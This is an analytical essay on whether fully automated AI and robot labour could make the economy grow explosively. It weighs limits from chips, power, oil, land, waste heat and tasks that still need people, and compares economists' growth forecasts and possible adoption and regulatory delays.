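Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch what they did and advise them as they went along. It could also use the recordings to improve the whole factory, or reschedule a building project whenever one crew fell behind. Davidson and Hadshar's note for Forethought puts the possible gain at about tenfold:

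| Source of the gain | Increase in physical output |
|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 times |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 times |
| More people in manual work | about 2 times |
| Total | about 10 times |

The figure for workers comes from studies in which a firm's best people produced 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The figure for organisations comes from a similar comparison of top and average firms. The number of manual workers could double because AI would have taken over office jobs, freeing many people for other work.

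Davidson and Hadshar say they are uncertain about all three numbers, and there are reasons to think the total is too high. Top firms presumably also have better workers and equipment, so multiplying the gains counts some of them twice. Extra workers also need machines. In the Cobb–Douglas formula, doubling both the number of workers and their quality quadruples labour, but this raises output only 2.5-fold if the machines stay the same. Tripling that to account for better management gives a total of 7.6. If better management only doubled output, the total would be 5.

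Electricity is another difficulty. The summary of the Forethought note says the tenfold increase could come within a few years, but in Binder's model electricity only quadruples in about six years. The model holds production methods fixed, so it leaves out any ways AI might find to use less electricity. But power stations already run day and night, and workers with better advice can't get much more out of them. A tenfold gain therefore seems more believable on a building site than across all of industry.

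The gain, whatever its size, would be a one-time increase in output, because people can only work so efficiently. After that, growth would depend on robots. The extra output could still matter a great deal if people used it to build the first robot factories, gear plants and power stations.

### Chips and power

Once robots can build robots, things that are hard to make or mine would run short next. Advanced chips would probably be among the first. Binder's eight-chip server has about as much computing power as 30 brains, so 10 million robots working nonstop would need about 2.7 million chips. Todd's billion robots would need about 270 million chips for each year's production.

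Chipmakers can't expand by converting car plants. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most powerful AI chips, so it would have to expand its factories before chipmakers could expand theirs. Older kinds of chip would be easier to make in large numbers.

Power would be the next constraint, with most of the extra demand coming from making steel, cement and machines rather than from running the robots. By Binder's figures, a robot uses about 1 kW and a server about 12 kW, so a billion robots and their servers would need about 1.4 trillion watts. For comparison, the world already uses about 18 trillion watts of energy in all forms.

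The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares maximum growth rates for different energy sources, before accounting for construction delays. The nuclear and solar figures use costs projected for 2030.

| Energy source | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels, as now | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas five times as costly to extract | 0.58 | 14 months |
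| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |

The last two figures are somewhat generous. Nuclear plants take a long time to build, and four hours of batteries wouldn't keep a factory running through the night.

Solar power slows growth because panels are expensive to replace. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that, with present technology, a solar-powered electricity industry would take 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself. Machine tool makers would need about a month, and steelworks less than three weeks.

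### Oil and ores

Binder expects only one natural resource, oil, to run seriously short. People have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and building four times today's capital stock would use up most of the rest. If oil use grew as fast as electricity does in Binder's model, this would happen about six years after full automation.

Growth could continue past that point, since there is enough coal for a far larger economy, but burning it would be catastrophic for the climate. Vehicles and furnaces could run on electricity instead, but the economy would then grow at the slower rates in the table.

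Metals are much less of a problem. Miners have used up the richest copper deposits, and the average copper content of ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today. When the metal content halves, they have to dig up and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal. Binder estimates that over the first several doublings, mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would take two to three times as much equipment per tonne, and mining iron about 1.5 times as much. But mining is such a small part of the economy that this would lower the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.77.

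Some materials would run short later if solar power kept expanding. For the thin, short-lived panels that Binder designed, known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out before solar capacity reached 100 trillion watts, about five times the world's present energy use. Iodine can also come from seawater, and other designs might avoid caesium. Tin would run short before capacity reached 1,000 trillion watts.

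Binder writes that copper would become a limit only after panels covered most of the world's land. That seems to rely on undiscovered copper. Covering all land would take 5.3 billion tonnes, and identified deposits hold about 1.5 billion, enough for less than a third of the land.

### Land and heat

Solar panels on all the world's land could supply about 6,000 trillion watts, or 330 times what people use now, but they would leave nowhere to grow food. Shulman's estimate includes the oceans, where most sunlight falls. He suggests that people might capture 5–10% of the about 200,000 trillion watts of sunlight that reach the top of the atmosphere, or roughly 550 to 1,100 times present use. Forethought's estimate of the limit is higher, at about 3,000 times present use.

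If the economy doubled every year, the ninefold difference between these estimates would amount to only about three years of growth. A 330-fold increase takes between eight and nine doublings, and a 3,000-fold increase takes between eleven and twelve.

Nuclear power would need much less land, but waste heat would limit it. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the planet anyway, whereas nuclear reactors add new heat. Shulman notes that with enough reactors the oceans would eventually boil, and he considers waste heat the hardest limit to engineer around.

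Heat from reactors would start to matter at roughly 100 times today's total energy use. The Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it, and that much extra heat would require it to radiate about 1.3% more energy. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the surface would warm by almost 1°C. At 1,000 times today's energy use, it would warm by about 9°C. Both are rough estimates that leave out feedbacks such as melting ice.

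Serious warming would therefore begin after seven to ten doublings, at about the same point as the shortage of land. Shulman expects energy-intensive industries to eventually move into space, where there is about 2 billion times as much solar energy. People would have good reasons to keep building long before then, since Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings.

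## What happens if some tasks still need people?

A shortage of people could stop growth long before a shortage of land or cooling did. Most of the calculations so far assume that machines can do every task production needs. If a few essential tasks still needed people, output could grow only while there were more people to move into those tasks. This is the strongest theoretical objection to the argument, because it could hold even if AI were extremely good at everything else.

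### Baumol's cost disease

Performing a string quartet takes as many musicians, and as many minutes, as it did two centuries ago. Musicians' wages have risen anyway, because otherwise many would have left for better-paid work. Concerts have therefore become expensive compared with manufactured goods. The economist William Baumol described this pattern in the 1960s, and economists now call it Baumol's cost disease.

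Uneven productivity growth also changes which industries matter for economic growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, point out that farming has shrunk towards zero as a share of GDP, and manufacturing has done the same in many countries, even though both became far more productive. Food became cheap, but people didn't eat proportionally more of it, so their spending moved to services such as health care. Economic growth then depends increasingly on the industries that improve slowly.

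Computers show the same effect. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of American business income that goes to computers peaked at about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%. The use of computing power grew enormously over those years, but its price fell even faster.

The strength of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. At zero, extra output of one task is worthless without more of the others, like left shoes without right ones. Between zero and one, extra output of the plentiful tasks raises total output by less and less, up to a ceiling. At one or above, enough of one task can make up for any shortage of another.

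### How far could output rise if people had to do 5% of the work?

A simple example is an economy with a hundred equally important tasks, each of which employs 1% of the workforce. AI then learns to do 95 of them, and each artificial worker does as much as one person. The example leaves out land and ordinary machines.

At first, the last five tasks don't limit growth. With one artificial worker per person, the economy can double its output of every task by moving some people from the 95 tasks to the five. As artificial workers are added, more people can move until everybody works on the five, which happens when there are 19 artificial workers per person. Each of the five tasks then has 20 times as many people as before, and output is 20 times as high.

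What happens next depends on the elasticity. If it is zero, output stops there. If it is 0.5, output can keep rising towards 400 times its original level as artificial workers multiply. In general, when people must do a share $f$ of the tasks and the elasticity is $\sigma$, the ceiling is

$$\left(\frac{1}{f}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

times the original output. This is a special case of a formula in Jones and Tonetti's appendix.

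Now suppose people can't switch, perhaps because the last five tasks take years to learn. The number of people doing them stays the same, and the exponent falls to $\sigma/(1-\sigma)$.

| Tasks that need people | Elasticity | Ceiling if workers switch | Ceiling if they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 20-fold | No increase |
| 5% | 0.3 | 72-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 5% | 0.5 | 400-fold | 20-fold |
| 30% | 0 | 3.3-fold | No increase |
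| 30% | 0.3 | 5.6-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 30% | 0.5 | 11-fold | 3.3-fold |

At one doubling a year, a 20-fold increase takes 4.3 years and a 400-fold increase takes 8.6 years. If 30% of tasks still need people, with the same elasticities, growth at that rate could last less than two years in the first case and about three and a half years in the second.

Growth would slow before output reached the 400-fold ceiling. If the total workforce, human and artificial, doubles every year and the elasticity is 0.5, output also doubles every year until it has risen 20-fold. Over the next five years it grows by 95%, 84%, 70%, 53% and 36%, and then growth falls below 30%. By that time, explosive growth has lasted a little over nine years and output is about 250 times its original level.

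This assumes that the economy can keep doubling its artificial workers, which may be impossible if building them requires some of the five tasks. But the industries that build machines could take people from elsewhere. If those industries employed a fifth of the workforce today and all other workers joined them in the few tasks there that still need people, their output could rise 100-fold even with an elasticity of zero. The rest of the economy would have to run without human workers in the meantime.

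Whether displaced workers switch jobs matters a lot in Jones and Tonetti's examples. They ask what would happen if AI did all cognitive work infinitely well. About two-thirds of GDP goes to labour, and they assume half of that pays for cognitive work. With an elasticity of 0.3, output would rise by less than a fifth. However, their calculation holds the amount of other work fixed. If all the displaced office workers moved into physical jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same model would give a gain of nearly half.

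### How easily can one task make up for another?

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, based on studies of how easily machines replace workers. They cite a review with an average estimate of 0.3 and two recent studies with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. These estimates include the effect of firms automating more tasks when wages rise. Replacing workers would be harder if the set of automated tasks were fixed, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower than the estimates.

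Economists who model AI-driven growth often use higher elasticities. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a range of 0.5 to 0.67 in earlier models, adopts 0.61, and tests values from 0 to 0.83. If people must do 5% of tasks and can switch to those tasks from other work, an elasticity of 0.61 raises the ceiling from 72-fold to about 2,200-fold. At 0.83 the ceiling is about 45 million-fold, and the economy would run out of land and cooling long before reaching it.

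These gaps look smaller when measured in years. A 72-fold increase is about six doublings, and a 2,200-fold increase is about eleven. Which figure is right makes little difference to a forecast of the first five years, provided only a few tasks are left and people can move into them.

The estimates all describe how firms responded to moderate changes in wages and machine prices. In the example, there would be about 600 artificial workers for every person by the end of the nine years of explosive growth, and nobody knows whether an elasticity measured today would still apply.

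### What does past automation suggest?

Growth has stayed steady through a century of automation, which is puzzling if automation speeds up growth. Aghion and colleagues offer an explanation with one version of their model, in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Growth is steady in the long run because people who lose one task move into the remaining ones. Machines end up doing almost all the tasks, but their owners still receive only about a third of income because the few human tasks have become so valuable.

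In the same framework, growth explodes once machines can do every task, but it can explode much sooner if the elasticity is exactly one. Machines might then need to do only half the tasks in production and half in research, as long as new ideas raise output strongly enough. Aghion and colleagues consider an elasticity below one more natural, because at higher values people soon stop being essential to research.

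Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much past automation contributed to productivity growth. They had ChatGPT's research tool list tasks that American businesses have always needed, and estimate how much of each was automated in different years. The average share automated rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Over that period, machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's at theirs. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had kept improving, the economy would have lost 87% of its productivity growth.

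The ChatGPT estimates are the weakest part of this, and Jones and Tonetti themselves call the measurement "heroic". If automation was only half as fast as estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

They then project the model forward in two ways. In the first, AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

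| | Like business since 1950 | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Economic growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If no task needs people forever | Little extra growth for 75 years | Infinite income before 2060 |

If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year in both cases, which is how fast Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their work.

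Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, his term for essential tasks that hold back the rest. In a May 2026 talk of the same name, he presented newer simulations. In the faster case, every kind of machine improves like a computer, and growth reaches 13% by 2040. That is still less than half the explosive rate, but growth keeps rising afterwards unless some tasks always need people.

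Automation also helps research, which leads to more automation. Whether this feedback makes growth explode depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call $\Phi$, which is roughly

$$\Phi \approx \frac{0.5\% + \dfrac{x}{1-\sigma}}{3\%}$$

Here $x$ is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5% is people's own improvement, and 3% is the present growth of total output. Growth explodes if $\Phi$ is above 1. It is just below 1 in the slower case and about 2 in the faster one. With an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.3, the slower case would give about 1.3, so growth would eventually explode there too. (This is only a rough check, because other parts of the model would also need adjusting.)

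In both cases, machines start by taking over only a few percent of the remaining human tasks each year. An AI that could learn any job would presumably take over many more. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) notes that the model's basic parts would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years earlier. The model has no artificial workers that multiply with investment, and no way for AI to improve itself faster than other technologies improve.

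*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post Bayesian Investor wrote after a talk by Jones, attributes nearly all of the disagreement to expectations about robots. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match typical people at general physical work around 2030, whereas Jones and Tonetti's slower case implies the 2040s or later. The post predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. It argues that the elasticity stops mattering for human labour once no essential task needs people, though other weak links, such as energy, would remain.

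Jones and Tonetti's projections are therefore good evidence that piecemeal automation, even if fast, wouldn't produce explosive growth soon. They are much weaker evidence about an AI that can do nearly everything, because their data include no comparable technology.

### Would machines eventually take over the last tasks?

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work is essential for growth, meaning that output can't keep rising forever unless the amount or value of this work rises too. Restrepo's possible examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Output can keep growing without more supplementary work, and without that work becoming ever more valuable. This kind might include hospitality, literature and, Restrepo suggests, academic economics.

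Restrepo proves that machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If AI specialised in some bottlenecks and left the others to people, the economy would produce more and more of the first kind as computing power grew, but a fixed amount of the second. Each extra hour of the human work would become so valuable that even a very inefficient machine would be worth using for it. Once machines do all the bottlenecks, output grows as fast as computing power, or faster if AI also does research.

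The proof assumes that AI can do every task at some finite cost. Under that assumption, a task can't remain a bottleneck forever just because it is expensive to automate. But the proof doesn't establish that machines will be able to do every task, and it gives no dates. Restrepo also treats the growth of computing power as given, so economic growth becomes explosive only if computing power grows explosively.

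*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) briefly extends the model to the case where physical work is much harder to automate. Picking up a cup has generally been harder for robots than algebra has been for computers, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. In the paper's numerical example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as an hour of cognitive work, and computing power grows by about 22% a year. Machines can then do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years, but all the physical work only after about 92.

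The 80-year gap depends heavily on that growth rate. If computing power doubled every ten months, as Nvidia's total capacity has, the same example would give about 3 years for cognitive work and 22 for physical work. The factor of ten million is also very uncertain. Bara's example also leaves out workplace redesign, which by late 2026 often let engineers avoid the hardest physical tasks.

Bara also considers physical tasks that machines can never do. If physical and cognitive work matter equally and nothing else improves, output then grows half as fast as computing power. With computing power doubling every ten months, output would still grow about 50% a year. But this result assumes an elasticity of substitution of one. At 0.5, if people had to do half of all tasks, output could never rise more than fourfold.

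Economic incentives also favor automating the remaining tasks. In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu argued that tasks that hold back growth become expensive, so investors will pay the most to automate them. Similarly, in Farboodi and colleagues' model of machines that learn from the work they do, when tasks can't easily replace one another, more capital goes to the tasks with the least data and automation keeps advancing. Coey also expects inventors to concentrate on bottlenecks, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model new ideas help with all tasks at once.

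Clancy replied that this incentive has always existed. Wages have risen, research spending has grown, and computers have taken over the work of human calculators, yet growth per person has stayed at about 2%. Besiroglu answered that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and required costly changes elsewhere, while a general AI could take over many tasks at once. This distinction seems fair, but it makes the case for explosive growth depend on AI being unlike previous automation, which the historical record can't confirm.

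Besiroglu also pointed out that growth held back by a bottleneck can arrive later, once the bottleneck is removed. In the worked example with an elasticity of 0.5 and 600 artificial workers per person, output is about 250 times its original level. If machines then learned the last five tasks, output could quickly rise to about 600 times the original level without any more workers. At an elasticity of zero, the delayed growth could in theory be far larger, but investors would have had no reason to build artificial workers that couldn't add to output.

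### When do the replies answer the objection?

Shulman and Binder reply that full automation by definition means machines can do everything production needs, which leaves no human task for Baumol's effect to make expensive. This is a good answer to someone who accepts that machines will be able to do all the work but overlooks that assumption when predicting that Baumol's effect will hold growth to 3%.

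Clancy doubts the assumption of full automation. He expects "a billion little bottlenecks", including missing data, licences, scarce materials and jobs that an AI could learn only at the speed of an apprentice. Replying that full automation excludes bottlenecks just repeats the assumption he doubts. Binder's claim that slow-growth forecasts amount to forecasts about technology is therefore useful mainly for showing where the disagreement lies.

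Erdil and Besiroglu's second reply doesn't depend on full automation. If the ceiling on output is far above the present level, growth could still be explosive for a time before output reaches it. In the debate, Besiroglu estimated that output could still rise 10- to 100-fold if AI couldn't do 25% of tasks. The formula for the ceiling gives that range for elasticities between about 0.4 and 0.7, if people can move to the tasks AI can't do. At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, output would rise only about sevenfold.

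Even if automation can raise output a great deal, growth is explosive only if the automation happens quickly. If output rises 20-fold over 10 years, growth averages 35% a year. Spread over 50 years, the same increase averages about 6%, and over a century only 3%, which is no faster than today. In Jones and Tonetti's history, machines took over most of the measured tasks slowly, without any burst of growth.

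So the reply works when few tasks still need people, workers can move into those tasks, and machines take over the rest within a decade or two. Industry may roughly meet the first condition, since Binder guesses that today's robot hardware, controlled by a capable AI, could do all but a few percent of its tasks. The second is harder to judge. Automating office work would free a very large number of people, and AI could guide them through unfamiliar repairs, but a former accountant might still take months to become useful on a building site.

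The reply fails if the remaining tasks are numerous or closed to newcomers. It also fails if they are spread through the industries that make robots and chips, because then the artificial workforce can't keep doubling. For instance, a chip factory that needs a specialist with ten years' experience can't hire a hundred retrained clerks instead.

### Research that has to wait for experiments

Clancy points out that researchers often have to wait for a disease to progress or a social programme to have an effect, and that engineers often have to build and launch a rocket, which sometimes explodes, before they can improve the design.

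Even AI that thinks instantly would speed up a task only a little if most of the time goes on waiting. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, two for thinking and eight for trials. If AI did the thinking instantly, development would still take eight years, which is only 1.25 times as fast. If thinking and trials took five years each, instant thinking would make development twice as fast.

Besiroglu replied that researchers could run many experiments at once, design them better, and replace some of them with simulations. A company might launch a hundred rocket designs together rather than one a year. This would be wasteful by today's standards, but a much richer economy could afford it.

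Running experiments in parallel can require far more of them, though. Suppose a design involves ten yes-or-no choices, and engineers normally test them one at a time, spending a year on each. To finish in one year, they would have to test every combination, or 1,024 designs instead of ten. With twenty choices, they would have to test more than a million. If the choices don't affect one another, engineers can test each one separately at the same time, so twenty tests are enough. Parallel experiments therefore help most where researchers already understand roughly how the parts interact. Clancy considered such replies speculative, and nobody has yet shown, for example, that simulations can replace late-stage drug trials.

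Slow experiments would mainly keep growth from accelerating, since copying existing machines can produce growth without new discoveries. But they could also delay the start of that growth, because engineers first have to develop robots that can do the work, and this requires slow tests such as running a robot hand until it wears out.

### Services people want from other people

People may want a person to provide some services even if a machine could do so equally well. Clancy notes that people still go to concerts and plays although they can listen to or watch the best performances ever recorded. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for decades, including professional sport.

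Childcare is a harder case. Shulman argued in his 80,000 Hours interview that many parents would come to prefer a robot nanny, because it could give a child attention at any hour, draw on experience with millions of other children, and never get tired or lose its temper. Restrepo makes a similar argument about therapists and doctors, and doubts that parents would keep a sick child from a far better diagnosis because it lacked a human touch. Restrepo therefore treats the lack of a human touch as a disadvantage that enough computing power can make up for.

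This is convincing when people mainly want a result, such as a healthy or well-taught child, but less so when the person doing the work is part of what they are paying for. Fans still watch people play chess even though programs have outplayed human champions for decades, and neither a better program nor more computing power is a substitute for the human players.

Such preferences could hold down measured GDP growth. Suppose people spend 20% of their income on services they insist on getting from people, and the supply of those services stays fixed while output of everything else doubles every year. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, each doubling halves spending on machine-made things relative to spending on human services.

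| Doublings of machine-made output | Share of spending on machine-made output | Growth of GDP at that share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 74% a year |
| 1 | 67% | 59% a year |
| 2 | 50% | 41% a year |
| 3 | 33% | 26% a year |

GDP growth would fall below the explosive rate after about three years, even though factories would still be doubling their output every year. Growth by Binder's physical measure wouldn't have slowed. Coey (2025) argued that AI could transform large parts of the economy and greatly raise living standards even if cost disease kept overall growth weak.

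A preference for people limits physical growth only if it applies to tasks that production depends on. A preference for human musicians wouldn't slow the construction of power stations, but voters might also insist that human officials grant planning permission, which could. If every new factory needed approval from one of a fixed number of officials, those officials would be a bottleneck with an elasticity of substitution close to zero, however well AI could do their job. Voters could remove this limit by changing the law, unlike a limit on what robots can do.

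## Why do many economists expect much slower growth?

Bottleneck tasks are only part of the reason most economists expect nothing close to explosive growth. Many also expect businesses to adopt AI slowly, and some expect political trouble or shortages of energy and chips to hold it back. In the most detailed survey on the question, the median economist forecast that the US economy would grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s even if AI could outperform people at most work by 2030.

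### What do economists forecast?

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI at companies or policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with unusually accurate forecasting records, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and the researchers paid participants for the roughly eight hours it took to complete.

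Participants forecast American growth based on their own expectations about AI, and then under three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI can compete with "the best human minds and workers, and can surpass them". It does at least as well as any freelance programmer, bookkeeper or call-centre worker, finishes years of research in months or even days, and can run a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots can fix the plumbing in any home in the world and do the most dexterous tasks in advanced factories. The scenario requires AI and robots to do all this as reliably as human professionals and at no greater cost.

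| Group | Expected growth, 2045–2049 | Growth in the rapid scenario | Typical 80% range in the rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The growth figures are medians, so half of each group gave a higher number. A quarter of the AI experts put growth in the rapid scenario at 10% or more, but no group's median is close to 30%. At the economists' median of 3.5% a year, output would take 20 years to double.

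Economists' older estimates are often even lower because they are about the AI of their time. Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. He thought most of the tasks AI could affect were either of low value or too hard to automate reliably. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts his results into about 0.12% of extra GDP growth a year. It compares this with a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could raise GDP by 7% over ten years, and with Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of this decade.

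Acemoglu's figure is now mainly of historical interest. It was a reasonable estimate for chatbots that helped with some office tasks, but it has little bearing on the effects of machines that could build a factory.

### Do they doubt the technology or its effects?

Economists can expect slow growth because they doubt that full automation will happen, or because they doubt that it would speed up growth much. One economist might give full automation this century a 20% chance, and explosive growth a 50% chance if it happens. Another might put those chances at 80% and 12.5%. Both would then put the chance of explosive growth through full automation at 10%, even though they disagree on each step.

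In their 2023 debate, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% and Clancy put it at 10–20%, both assuming that AI could already do the vast majority of human work. They therefore disagree mostly about the effects of such AI.

AI researchers have given inconsistent answers about when full automation will come. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in the latest large survey, their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. A year earlier, the median date for full automation was 2164. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on whether the question is about tasks or occupations. The survey also dates from 2023, before most of the relevant progress.

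Economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average, with a median of 10%. In February 2026 the researchers put a shorter version of the questions to a different panel. The median economist there gave the scenario a 20% chance, but the median forecast for growth in that scenario was only slightly higher than in the main survey, at 4.0% compared with 3.5%. Because the panels contained different people, these differences aren't good evidence of a trend. Both surveys ended before OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and economists might now think the rapid scenario more likely. They have less reason to change their growth forecasts for that scenario, since they made them assuming that AI would become this capable.

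Karger and colleagues also measured why the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 varied. Disagreement about how likely each scenario was accounted for only about 0.3% of the total variation, and disagreement about growth within a scenario accounted for 16%. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. The researchers conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of AI, though the economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025.

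This result arises partly because the economists expect even rapid AI progress to add little to growth. If one economist gives rapid progress a 7% chance and another 20%, and both think it would add one percentage point to growth, their forecasts differ by only 0.13 points. If both instead thought it would raise growth to 30%, the same probabilities would put their forecasts more than three points apart.

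The rapid scenario also isn't quite full automation. Participants who departed from the description mostly imagined that AI's thinking would improve faster than robots' physical work. An economist who expected factories to still employ many people could forecast 3.5% growth without disagreeing with Binder about the effects of full automation.

Still, the scenario comes close, and it describes 2030. Cunningham points out in *Taking AGI Literally*, an unfinished draft, that another 20 years of progress would follow. Even if robots lagged behind at first, something else would have to hold growth back for two decades to keep it at the forecast 3.5% in the late 2040s. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have stuck too closely to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently, so the reasons economists gave are more informative than their forecasts.

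### Would slow adoption only delay the boom?

The most common reason economists gave for expecting modest growth despite capable AI was that businesses are slow to adopt new technology. They compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to raise productivity noticeably.

Cunningham replies that even a very long lag would only postpone the boom. He imagines 100 million AIs that can each do a person's work and whose number doubles every year. He says doubling the labour supply would raise GDP by a third, but his formula, Cobb–Douglas with two-thirds of output going to labour, gives 59%, because $2^{2/3}$ is about 1.59. His estimate is therefore too low, but the error doesn't affect his argument about adoption, which assumes that potential output soon doubles every year.

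Potential output here means what the economy could produce if everybody used the available AI well. Cunningham supposes that actual output closes half of the gap with potential output every 20 years. In symbols,

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = k\,(P - Y), \qquad k = \frac{\ln 2}{20}$$

where $Y$ is actual output and $P$ is potential output. If both start at 1 and $P$ doubles every year, $Y$ grows by only 1.5% in the first year. But it grows by 15% in the third year and 46% in the fifth. Eventually the economy produces only a twenty-first of what it could, but its output still doubles every year. Since potential output takes 4.4 years to grow 21-fold, a 20-year lag delays the boom by just 4.4 years.

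The weak point is that Cunningham lets the number of AIs double whether or not anybody uses them. Someone has to pay for the chips and robots, and machines that sit idle earn nothing. Suppose that potential output can grow only as fast as actual output pays for it:

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = (\ln 2)\,Y$$

Output would still double every year without a lag, but a lag makes growth permanently slower, even on the generous assumption that the economy reinvests everything it makes.

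| Time to close half the gap | Delay if AIs multiply regardless | Lasting growth if output has to pay for them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.6 years | 41% a year |
| 5 years | 2.6 years | 28% a year |
| 10 years | 3.5 years | 21% a year |
| 20 years | 4.4 years | 15% a year |

With the 20-year lag, output doubles every five years. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but it isn't explosive.

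The truth is probably somewhere between the two columns. Investors can pay for AI out of other income for some years, as technology companies have done so far, but they are unlikely to continue if customer demand never follows.

Much of the delay in adopting electricity came from old factories, which had to rearrange their machines and retrain their staff. A new factory designed for robots would have nothing to rearrange, and a capable AI could do much of the work of installing itself. New factories could use electricity well too, but at ordinary growth rates they took decades to outnumber the old ones. In an economy that doubled every two years, new factories would outnumber old ones within a few years.

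If the industries that make machines, chips and energy adopted AI within a couple of years, a twenty-year lag at law firms and hospitals would matter much less to physical growth. The long lags of the past are good evidence that most existing firms will change slowly, but weaker evidence about new firms in the few industries that an automated economy would need in order to expand.

### Could laws and deliberate slowing hold growth back?

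Cunningham makes a similar argument about regulation. Rules already keep output below its potential, but if potential output doubled every year, the rules would have to keep tightening to stop actual output from rising. The rewards for evading them would also grow.

This is right about rules that waste a fixed share of output. If regulation cut output in half, the economy would lose one doubling and then grow as fast as before. But a rule that makes every new factory wait slows every doubling. Using the delay formula from the section on working hours and Binder's central growth rate of 0.788, a two-year wait before any new equipment starts work would reduce growth to about 45% a year. A five-year wait would reduce it to 27%, just below the explosive rate. Getting permission for a mine or a long power line in a rich country often takes at least that long, so governments could prevent explosive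 growth by keeping some present procedures and applying them to everything.

Governments might also slow AI deliberately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed new laws for the leading AI companies. The laws would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training runs. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it was supposed to control.

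The 90-day waiting period alone wouldn't affect economic growth much. If a much stronger model would otherwise arrive every six months, the wait would extend the interval to nine months. AI would improve more slowly, and full automation might come later, but companies could keep copying existing models and building robots. Amodei also opposes a general pause. The power to block training runs could have a larger effect if a government used it to stop models good enough to run factories.

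The usual reply is that no country would risk holding back while its rivals went ahead. If two economies start out equal, and one grows by 30% a year while the other grows by 3%, the first will be about ten times as large after a decade, which a government that feared its neighbour would find hard to accept.

Competition also gives countries a reason to slow each other down. The United States has already banned imports of some Chinese robots. A handful of governments could restrict advanced chips for everyone, because only one company makes the machines needed to print the most powerful ones. And countries have sometimes held back from a valuable technology for decades, as several rich countries did with nuclear power. But the rewards for defying a ban on robots would be far greater, so competition makes a lasting worldwide slowdown unlikely, though not impossible, without an agreement between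 the main powers.

### Who would buy the output, and who would reinvest it?

If machines did most of the work, many people would lose the wages they now spend, but total purchasing power wouldn't disappear, because every dollar of output is also a dollar of income for somebody. Purchasing power would move from workers to the owners of machines, and to governments if they taxed those owners. In Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario, economists expect labour's share of output to fall from about 55% now to 45% by 2050.

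Owners could spend their income on themselves or on more machines. While the economy was expanding as fast as possible, most sales would be between firms rather than to consumers. Steelworks would sell to machine builders, who would sell to steelworks and power companies.

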